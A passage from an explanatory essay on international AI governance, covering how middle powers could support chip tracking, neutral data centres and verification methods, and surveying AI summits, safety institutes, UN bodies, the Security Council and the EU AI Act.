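The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have the most direct influence, because they supply equipment or parts that both the United States and China want. They could make those sales conditional on chip tracking. But the United States already presses them to restrict sales to China, so China would accept their role only if the same conditions applied to American buyers.

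Other countries could host the neutral data centres. Harack and colleagues favour a host that isn't closely aligned with the United States or China, and think hosting would give that country little power of its own. If the United States and China also moved some of their ordinary AI work to these sites, whichever broke the agreement would lose access to part of its computing power. Both would have to trust the host not to seize the equipment.

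Middle powers can also develop verification methods before the superpowers want them. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect underground nuclear tests with a worldwide network of seismic stations. Their work was ready when governments negotiated a complete test ban two decades later. Britain may be best placed to do something similar for AI. The blogger tomsmilton notes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing. The institute also took part in the demonstration with Anthropic and OpenMined. Chinese officials might see British inspectors as American allies, so China would have to be able to check the methods for itself.

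### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

Existing international bodies mostly share information.

| Arrangement | What it does | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | Produce declarations, an international scientific report and some company promises | Companies that choose to keep their promises |
| Network of AI safety institutes, since 2024 | Develops and compares tests | Nobody |
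| UN scientific panel, set up in 2025 | Summarises the evidence on AI for governments | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, set up in 2025 | Brings governments together to discuss policy | Nobody |
| UN Security Council | Has held briefings on AI | Nobody so far, though it could bind every member |
| EU AI Act | Sets rules for models sold in 27 countries | Developers that want to sell there |

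At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China signed the same statement about the dangers of frontier AI. The second, in Seoul in 2024, came closest to restraint because sixteen companies, including Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, and nobody can penalise them for breaking the promise. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 gave more attention to the benefits of AI and access to it.

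The network of institutes began with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It has since dropped the word "safety" from its name. Its joint tests could help build the common measurements an agreement would need, but it has no right to inspect a company or delay a model.

The UN bodies, by contrast, include China and nearly every other country. The 40-member scientific panel must write reports that are relevant to policy but don't recommend any. It also can't consider military uses of AI, which many governments worry about most. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against appointing the panel's members, in line with Trump's opposition to global regulation.

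On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. The briefing required nothing of any company or country. Unlike the other UN bodies, the council can issue orders that bind all members and back them with sanctions. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order, so the council could extend an agreement between the United States and China to countries that stay outside it, but could not force either the United States or China to accept one.
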